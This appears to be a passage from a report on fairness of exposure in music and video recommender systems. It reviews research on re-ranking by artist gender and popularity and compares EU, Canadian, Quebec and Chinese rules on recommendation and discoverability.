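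Exposure proportional to relevance can be impossible. With two songs by men and two by women, putting the men's songs first every time gives them only 1.75 times the exposure of the women's. If the men's songs are twice as relevant, no order gives them enough exposure. Adding songs that belong to neither group can solve this by widening the range of possible exposure.

The calculation also grows quickly, since 1,000 candidate songs require a million probabilities. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the method to lists that show only the top few items. A list of ten songs then requires only 10,000 probabilities.

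### Spreading fairness over many lists

Biega and colleagues keep running totals of how much attention each item has received and how much it has deserved, based on its relevance. For each new list, their algorithm looks for the order that brings the two totals closest together across all items.

Suppose only the top song gets any attention, and two songs have 51% and 49% of the relevance. Over two lists, their fair shares are 1.02 and 0.98 units of attention. If each song comes first once, both get 1 unit, and the total mismatch is 0.04. If the more relevant song comes first both times, the mismatch is 1.96.

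A quality limit stops the algorithm from promoting items that suit a user badly. The designer sets how much of the original list's quality, measured by NDCG, each new list must keep. At 100%, the algorithm can swap only items with equal scores.

The limit on quality loss matters most when relevance falls steeply from one item to the next. In tests with 100 artificial items and all attention on the top place, the mismatch between attention and relevance returned to zero every 100 lists when the items were equally relevant. When relevance fell exponentially, the algorithm could not change the order at all if it had to keep at least half of the quality.

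The method also reduced the mismatch for Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. But with up to 4,529 listings taking turns at the top, bringing the mismatch close to zero could take thousands of lists. Biega and colleagues found that items which appear in few rankings need a longer period, so an obscure musician whom the system considers for only a few listeners might wait a long time to reach the top. The tests also relied on assumed patterns of attention, so they don't show how real users would respond.

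A service must also choose whether to track exposure by artist or by record label. If it tracks by label, labels with large catalogues get more exposure. Biega and colleagues call this a policy question. The artists interviewed in Spanish disagreed about a similar question, whether a bigger catalogue should lead to more recommendations.

### Moving women up the list

The same interviews led to a simple re-ranking method. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) first tested ALS, a form of matrix factorisation, on the histories of 112,291 Last.fm users, including only solo artists whose gender they knew. Women accounted for 25.3% of users' listening and 25.4% of the recommended artists, so ALS reproduced the imbalance almost exactly. But in the recommendation lists, the first man appeared on average between first and second place, and the first woman in about eighth.

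That second gap is hard to interpret because differences between listeners can produce it. Suppose half of the listeners get long lists in which 45% of the artists are women, the other half get long lists with 5%, and each list is in random order. The first woman then appears in eleventh place on average, compared with fourth if every list had 25%, although women's average share of the artists and their share of position-weighted exposure are 25% in both cases.

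The re-ranking method moves every man down by λ places. If λ is 7 and a woman is in seventh place behind six men, she moves to the top. In the simulation, every user played all ten recommended artists, and the researchers then retrained ALS on the results. They repeated this 20 times.

With λ at 7, women's share of recommendations rose to almost 2 percentage points above their share of the original listening, and average accuracy was 4.9% lower than without re-ranking. With λ at 20, their share rose by more than 6 points and accuracy was 15.0% lower. Ferraro and colleagues say that a λ of 7 achieved a good long-term balance, but they mean balance in where the first man and woman appeared, and women still received about 27% of recommendations.

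The re-ranker had to move fewer artists as the rounds passed, because ALS had learned from the simulated plays to recommend more women. This result assumes that users play whatever the system recommends, but real listeners might skip the added artists. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer later simulated different ways users might choose what to play, and found that the re-ranking strategy affected gender fairness over time more than the choice model did. The result therefore depends less on that assumption, but neither study tested the method on real listeners.

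A higher share of recommendations for women does not always benefit many of them. When Ferraro, Serra and Bauer recommended songs instead of artists, women got 67% of the places in a popularity chart, compared with 29% under ALS. But the chart included only 130 different songs by women, while ALS recommended 18,825.

### Artist diversity and satisfaction on Spotify

*Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018) studies the trade-off between relevance, fairness to artists and listeners' satisfaction. It uses counterfactual evaluation, which estimates from past data how people would have responded to a different system. *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4* (Mehrotra and Carterette, 2020) summarises the results, expressing fairness as the diversity of artists.

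| Policy | Loss of artist diversity | Loss of relevance | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Artist diversity only | 0% | 57.7% | −32.2% |
| Weighted mix of the two | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Guaranteed minimum relevance | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Adapted to each listener's taste for diversity | 15.0% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

Very few sets of music scored highly on both relevance and artist diversity, so the system usually had to trade some of one for the other. The adapted policy gave up about twice as much relevance as the weighted mix, yet satisfaction rose. Which listeners receive the added diversity may matter more than how much of it there is.

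These figures are estimates, not live test results. They also measure overall artist diversity, so a policy could score well even if some artists never appeared.

### Showing viewers fewer stars

In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran a live experiment with a large short-video platform to test the effect of recommending fewer popular creators. From 8 to 15 January 2021, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators, fewer than 0.05% of all creators, to a random tenth of its users. Another tenth was the comparison group. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the two groups, all of whom had recently both watched and uploaded videos.

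The creators recommended to the treatment group were 25.6% less popular on average. People in this group spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos. The researchers found no change in the likes, comments and shares that each new video received over the next two years, so the extra videos do not seem to have been worse.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the increase. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see lesser-known creators may feel that they too could succeed. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

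The value of a new video determines whether the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 users watch 100,000 minutes and upload 100 videos a day. The experimental effects would reduce viewing by 1,340 minutes and add 2.7 videos, so each new video would have to be worth about 500 minutes of viewing to make up for the loss. A model the researchers fitted to the data suggests that recommending less popular creators is often best for the platform, but only for some groups of users.

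The sample comes from a group that provides about 90% of the platform's videos but only 30% of its viewing time, so it leaves out an important part of the effect on viewing time. People who never upload anything might also watch less, without making any videos in return. The experiment also did not measure what small creators gained from the extra exposure, because it compared viewers who saw different creators, not creators who got different amounts of exposure. The results may differ for music, since recording a song usually takes more work than filming a short video.

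Live tests of exposure rules on music services remain rare. Such a test would need to continue after the intervention ended, because the late-night campaign that Luo and colleagues studied had effects that outlasted it.

### Which baseline is fair

Even people who agree that women deserve a fair share of exposure may disagree about how large that share should be. The Last.fm data used by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer support at least three answers.

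| Baseline | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Population | about 50% |
| Solo artists of known gender in the catalogue | 23% |
| Users' listening | 25% |

Recommendations that are 25% women match women's share of listening and slightly exceed their share of the catalogue, but fall far short of their share of the population. One interviewed artist defended the population baseline, saying it would be "ridiculous" not to recommend women when they are half of the world's people. An objection is that a 50% share would give the average woman in this catalogue 3.3 times as much exposure as the average man. Supporters could reply that the catalogue reflects earlier barriers to women's careers, so using it as the standard would preserve the effects of those barriers.

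The listening baseline reflects what people play, but earlier recommendations, radio and marketing have influenced that too. A service can also look fair by this baseline because its recommendations match users' unequal listening habits. Spotify's recommendations passed this test, but Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer found in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* that women's share of recommended streams was still relatively low.

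Editors can also favour artists who are under-represented overall. According to the University of Minnesota's *Spotify is Powerful. Is it Biased?*, women and artists on independent labels benefited most from appearing on New Music Friday, a playlist curated and ranked by Spotify's staff. A service can therefore help women by one standard of fairness and still fall well short by another.

Similarly, a service could set the share of local music in its recommendations to match the country's share of the catalogue, the share in residents' current listening, or a quota. The results would also depend on how the service defined "local", as they did in the Deezer tests.

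### How a service knows who an artist is

A rule based on gender or nationality needs reliable data. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking* (2019) notes that services often cannot supply a re-ranking algorithm with each item's group. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer took artists' genders from MusicBrainz, a public music database, and found them for 64,745 solo artists in a dataset of about three million artists. If better-known artists are more likely to have a label, a rule that promotes labelled women could pass over the most obscure women.

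The researchers also left out bands, and they recognise that dividing artists into men and women does not reflect the range of gender identities. Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of data beyond the gender binary a "massive obstacle".

Guessing gender from names or photographs would introduce mistakes. If 25 of 100 artists are women and a classifier gets 10% of each group wrong, it will on average label 30 artists as women, but 7.5 of them, a quarter, will be men. It will also miss 2.5 women. Asking artists directly would be more accurate, although some may not want to tell a company their gender or may fear that listeners will see them as beneficiaries of a quota.

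Rules that apply to individual artists, such as the one Biega and colleagues proposed, need no such labels. If exposure is proportional to relevance for every artist, it is also proportional for every group. But this protects women only if the relevance scores are fair to them.

### Whether relevance scores are biased

Suppose listeners would like songs by women and men equally, with a true relevance of 0.6 for both, but the system has less data on the women's songs and scores them at 0.4. Proportional exposure then gives the women 40% instead of 50%, which is unfair even though the system follows the rule exactly.

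Singh and Joachims assume accurate relevance scores in their experiments, but acknowledge that real scores can be biased and point to methods for learning from biased clicks, such as the inverse-propensity weighting described earlier. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention when a service suspects bias and cannot confidently correct it. That would protect the women in this example, but would also give equal exposure to songs that really do appeal to fewer people.

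*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) proposes that when scores are uncertain, an item's chance of a high place should reflect the chance that it deserves one. If the system estimates a 60% chance that song A is better than song B, it should put A first in 60% of lists, not all of them. A weaker version guarantees only a set fraction of each chance. If that fraction is one half, B would come first in at least 20% of lists. This approach helps new artists about whom the system has little data, but not when the system's estimates are confident and wrong.

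It is also hard to measure how much listeners lose from fairness constraints because, as *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking* points out, the previous recommender influences the data used to judge the next one. The accuracy losses that Ferraro, Serra and Bauer report may therefore overstate the loss to listeners.

### Who bears the cost

When the number of recommendations is fixed, giving one artist more exposure means giving another less, and the artist who loses exposure may already be little known. For example, moving every man down seven places can push an unknown man out of the top ten while a famous woman moves up. A rule about gender can therefore widen the gap between famous and unknown artists.

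Listeners may also get less suitable music, and some may lose more than others. *Equity by Design* (2026) points out that certain groups of users may be harder to serve in the first place. An average loss of 5% could mean 5% for everyone, or 50% for one listener in ten and nothing for the rest. Patro and colleagues address this with a condition called envy-freeness, which means that no user should prefer another user's recommendations to their own.

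Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues found that promoting less popular songs made recommendations less familiar but gave people more of a sense of discovery, which could ultimately increase satisfaction. Spotify's researchers found that people varied widely in how well they tolerated recommendations outside their usual taste. The variety of someone's past listening did not predict whether such recommendations would reduce their engagement, so a service cannot rely on broad taste alone to decide who should receive them.

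A service can also recommend under-served artists when doing so is less likely to disappoint listeners. Mehrotra and Carterette describe research on broad searches such as "relaxing music", where the service has more flexibility because many songs would satisfy the listener. It doesn't have this flexibility when someone searches for a particular song.

Platforms decide how far to accept these trade-offs, and their interests differ from those of artists. Schirmer and colleagues argue that small content providers have little power to make a platform reduce popularity bias, whereas platforms already care about users' experience. They therefore expect platforms to be more likely to adopt a method that improves recommendations for users and also brings some benefit to creators. That benefit may be small, as it was with their own method, SPREE.

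## Laws on recommendation and evidence of their effects

Platforms have little reason to change what they recommend, so some governments have made rules. The European Union requires platforms to explain their recommendations and requires the largest ones to let users turn profiling off. Canada and Quebec want services to promote local work, and China restricts what recommendation algorithms may do. Checking whether a company has followed such rules is much easier than checking whether the rules have changed what anyone hears or watches.

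### Explanation and choice in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates online platforms, which store what users upload and show it to the public. Article 27 requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, along with any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them at any time, as DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains. The law firm Freshfields points out that platforms need not list every parameter or reveal how they weight each one. A platform can therefore state that watch history matters more than location without giving enough detail to show how strongly its recommender system favours hits.

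Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires them to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their recommenders create, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and children's mental health. The Act does not name narrow listening or unequal exposure for artists among these risks, so a platform could complete its assessment without measuring either.

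The European Commission's first list of very large platforms, published in April 2023, included YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, but not Spotify, Deezer or Netflix. Netflix licenses or produces what it shows instead of hosting users' uploads, so a large audience alone would not bring it under Article 38. The services that supplied most of the evidence on music listening were therefore not required to offer a feed without profiling.

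A feed without profiling would not necessarily be more varied. A platform could comply by listing posts in chronological order or by showing everyone the same popular items. In simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues, showing all Netflix viewers the same popular titles made viewing more concentrated by one measure. Roth and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations could keep people within a topic without using any information about them. Turning off profiling gives people more control over their data but may expose them to more popularity bias.

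### Whether people use the option

Campaigners argue that some platforms make the option hard to find. GFF (2025), a German civil rights organisation, filed a complaint against Meta under Articles 27 and 38. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that YouTube makes its alternative counter-intuitive and hard to reach. It argues that the legal safeguard becomes largely symbolic if profiling is the default and the alternative is hidden in menus. It wants regulators to make YouTube offer a genuine replacement for the default feed.

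Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) support part of this argument, advising platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards the one based on profiling. In the Netflix simulations, a popularity list reduced engagement, which gives platforms some support for arguing that personalised recommendations serve most people better. That would justify letting people choose personalisation, but not making the alternative hard to find.

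Article 38 sets no target for how many people should use the option, and there is little public evidence on its use. A quarter of users in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had already chosen X's chronological feed before it began, but they were Americans with two feeds to choose from, so the figure does not show how many Europeans use options introduced under the DSA.

Even an accurate count of the people who turn off profiling would not show how the option affects them, because they may already have unusual habits. A platform could estimate the effect by reminding randomly chosen users about the option. Suppose 15% of the reminded users use the unprofiled feed, compared with 5% of the others, and the reminded users watch an average of 10.1 genres a month, compared with 10 for the others. If the reminder affects viewing only by making people switch, the extra 0.1 genres comes from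 the additional 10% of users who switched. The estimated effect on those users is 0.1 / 0.10, or an average of one extra genre a month.

The Commission's main action on recommendation so far concerns compulsive use. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, breached the DSA. It said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service. If the Commission confirms the breach, it could impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A related investigation into "rabbit hole" effects, which is more relevant to filter bubbles, was still open in July 2026.

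### Canada's discoverability framework

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 extends broadcasting law to streaming services and requires them to promote and recommend Canadian programming. The regulator is the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). Its policy of 21 May 2026 defines content as discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for it (CRTC, 2026).

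*Navigating Discoverability in the Digital Era* (Salganik, Wiratama and colleagues, 2024) defines discoverability as the likelihood that people will interact with an item. A song that appears on every home screen but that nobody plays is discoverable under the CRTC's definition, but hardly at all under this one.

The CRTC expects services to include Canadian and Indigenous work in general recommendations and playlists, and not only in special Canadian sections. It also expects them to measure three things:

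- **Availability:** how much Canadian and Indigenous content the catalogue contains.
- **Prominence:** for example, how often the service shows this content to users.
- **Engagement:** for example, how often people click on it, or how long they listen or watch.

Prominence, plays and click rate can move in different directions. Suppose a service shows Canadian songs 100 times and gets 10 plays, then shows them 200 times and gets 12. Prominence has risen by 100% and plays by 20%, but the click rate has fallen from 10% to 6%. Whether the change looks like a success depends on which measure the regulator uses.

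The CRTC decided it was too early to set targets, because there is no standard way to measure availability and visibility, and services don't all use the same definition of Canadian content. Instead, it will agree conditions with each service, beginning with baseline measurements. It expects to review the whole framework after three years of measurement and reporting, and may then set requirements for the industry.

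Commissioner Bram Abramson dissented from this timetable. He supported the general approach but argued that the CRTC should have started work on common data standards immediately. If each service designs its own measurements, the regulator may be unable to compare them. Others worry about adopting flawed standards too early. Abramson acknowledged that risk but thought delay was more dangerous.

Missing labels show why he was concerned. If 30% of a service's plays are known to be Canadian, 50% are known to be foreign and 20% have no label, the true Canadian share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so a 40% target would be impossible to enforce. In October 2026, the CRTC (2026) launched a free, downloadable database to help people identify Canadian music, which should reduce this problem. The database will not settle what counts as Canadian, and the Deezer tests showed that a country's measured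 share of listening can depend heavily on how "local" is defined.

### How this differs from a radio quota

Canadian commercial radio stations have long had to devote at least 35% of their weekly popular music to Canadian songs. Everyone listening to a station hears the same songs, so a regulator can check compliance by examining what the station broadcast. On a streaming service, each listener gets a different selection and can ignore it.

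An average can therefore hide large differences between listeners. A streaming service could reach 35% by making Canadian music 60% of recommendations for half its listeners and 10% for the other half. If it gave the higher share to people who already played Canadian music, it would meet the target while doing little to introduce that music to anybody else. To detect this, a regulator would need to know both the average share and how it varies between listeners.

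| | Radio quota | Canada's framework | Quebec's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Share of songs broadcast | Availability and visibility of Canadian and Indigenous content | French-language content in catalogues, and how services recommend and display it |
| Minimum share | 35% of popular music on most commercial stations | None set in the May 2026 policy | The government may set one |
| What companies measure | Songs broadcast | Availability, prominence and engagement | Whatever non-personal data the minister requests on presence, discoverability and consumption |

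The Online Streaming Act also prevents the CRTC from requiring "the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code", according to a Canadian Press report published by CJME. The CRTC could still set a goal, such as a share of prominent recommendations, and let each service decide how to reach it, for example through re-ranking, staff-made playlists or a guaranteed minimum share of exposure.

### Quebec's power to set minimum shares

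Quebec's legislature unanimously adopted its own law on 11 December 2025. *Bill 109* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025) creates a right to discoverability of and access to original French-language cultural content. It lets the government set the quantity or proportion of this content that a platform must offer, and impose requirements for how the platform recommends, promotes or displays it.

A minimum share of a catalogue would be a weak tool for music. For example, a service with 100 million songs, 5 million of them in French, could meet a 10% French quota by adding about 5.6 million French songs or removing 50 million others. Neither change would put a French song on anyone's home screen. Geist (2025), a Canadian law professor, also asks how Spotify could meet a quota when anyone can upload content. Rules on what services must recommend would affect listeners more directly.

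Platforms may negotiate an alternative with the minister, for up to four years, if it achieves the law's aims at least as well. Companies that disobey a ministerial order face fines of $30,000 to $300,000 for a first offence, and each further day counts as a separate offence.

The minister must publish a report on the presence, discoverability and consumption of French-language content at least every three years. These reports could provide the before-and-after data needed to evaluate the law's effects. However, the law denies the public access to documents containing information that platforms supply, so outside researchers may be unable to check the minister's conclusions.

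### Where the Canadian rules stand

Both sets of rules remain unfinished. On 3 June 2026, the federal government announced that it would direct the CRTC to revisit its regulatory approach. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026) says the government was concerned that costs would be passed on to consumers. It adds that the CRTC's policy on audio was still to come. In August, after disagreements over discoverability helped end trade talks with the United States, the CRTC said it would go ahead with its rules. Unifor (2026), a Canadian union, welcomed the decision.

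As of 26 August 2026, streaming services had no specific discoverability rules to follow, according to CJME. Quebec's law takes effect only on dates set by its government, which had not yet developed the detailed rules. Compliance therefore could not have changed Canadian or French-language listening by that date, though services might have acted early in the hope of avoiding stricter requirements.

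Spotify, Apple, Amazon and a film industry association have also challenged the CRTC in court, but over a separate requirement to pay 5% of certain revenues into Canadian funds. The court heard the case in June 2025 and had not ruled a year later. The discoverability rules could remain even if the challenge succeeds.

### Arguments over promoting local work

The Digital Media Association (DIMA), which represents music streaming services, argues in *Let Canadians Choose* (2026) that listeners should decide what music they discover and are already overwhelmingly satisfied. Their satisfaction is limited evidence, because listeners can't miss songs they have never come across. However, the algorithms that Matrosova and colleagues trained on Deezer data recommended more local music than people played, so recommenders don't necessarily neglect it. Baseline measurements would show whether Canadian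 services have a problem to correct.

More specifically, YouTube warned that promoting certified Canadian content could show videos to people with no interest in them and reduce creators' income, as The Deep Dive (2025) reports. This could happen through the feedback loop if the system treats these viewers' low interest as a sign that a video is poor. Live tests of other interventions have had mixed results. Adding variety to the pass Culture app reduced clicks, but reserving places for little-known videos helped many of them find large audiences in the test by Su and colleagues. The effect probably depends on how carefully a service chooses viewers and how long it promotes a video before giving up on it.

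Other critics object to government influence over what people see. *U.S. Chamber Strongly Condemns Canada's Online Streaming Act* describes the federal rules as "editorial control over core business functions". *Trade Implications of Quebec's Cultural Sovereignty Streaming Act* (2025), from the US technology industry association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about Quebec's quotas and the province's power over recommendations. The digital rights group OpenMedia has criticised how Canada defines local work, according to The Deep Dive. A production gets bonus points for Canadian settings and characters only if every setting and lead character is Canadian, so a film set in both Montreal and Paris would not get them.

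Supporters reply that streaming services already influence what people find and compete with broadcasters who must follow quotas. The Directors Guild of Canada asked the CRTC to make platforms report how their recommendations and promotions bring content to audiences. Quebec's culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, defended the province's law, saying that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). Cartt's *Quebec legislature adopts law mandating French-language content discoverability on streaming platforms* reports that Quebec's producers' association called the law's adoption an "important step".

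Quebec's law may instead fail in court. Geist (2026) argues that it is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal responsibility, and expects the federal government to support a challenge if the law takes effect. The law's preamble already addresses this objection by asserting that Quebec may legislate on matters within its authority, whatever technology is involved.

### China's direct limits on algorithms

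China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers must offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. If a user turns it off, the provider must stop using it for that user at once. These rights resemble those under Article 38 of the DSA, but they are not limited to the largest platforms.

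The rules also restrict what algorithms may do, for example by banning their use to make children addicted to the internet. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the state and submit a self-assessment. By April 2023, 262 providers had done so. Registration gives officials information about an algorithm but doesn't show that its recommendations have become more varied.

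From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies ran a campaign against several problems with algorithms, including "information cocoons", a common Chinese term for something close to filter bubbles. The agencies told platforms to make recommendations more varied and to stop feeding users highly similar content.

Enforcing that instruction requires a way to decide when content is too similar. Measures of variety depend on how content is labelled, so a company could appear to fix an information cocoon by using narrower labels. It could also add unrelated videos that viewers immediately swipe past, which would make the feed more varied without changing what they watch.

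The available studies of Chinese platforms can't show whether the campaign worked. Li and colleagues followed Kuaishou users during 2021, before the rules took effect. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2026 that feeds still narrowed on Bilibili, but they simulated only two viewers and had no comparable measurements from before the campaign. Repeating the Kuaishou study with new users would show whether their feeds now stay varied for longer, although the company has probably changed its algorithm for other reasons too.

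The rules also give the state more influence over what people see. They ban algorithms from spreading information prohibited by law and require providers to uphold "mainstream values". The media scholar Jian Xu argues that Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with the political and ideological effects of algorithms, and notes that the transparency requirements do not apply to the government's own systems. A platform could meet a demand for variety by adding many topics to a feed without widening the range of political views, because it could still exclude political criticism.
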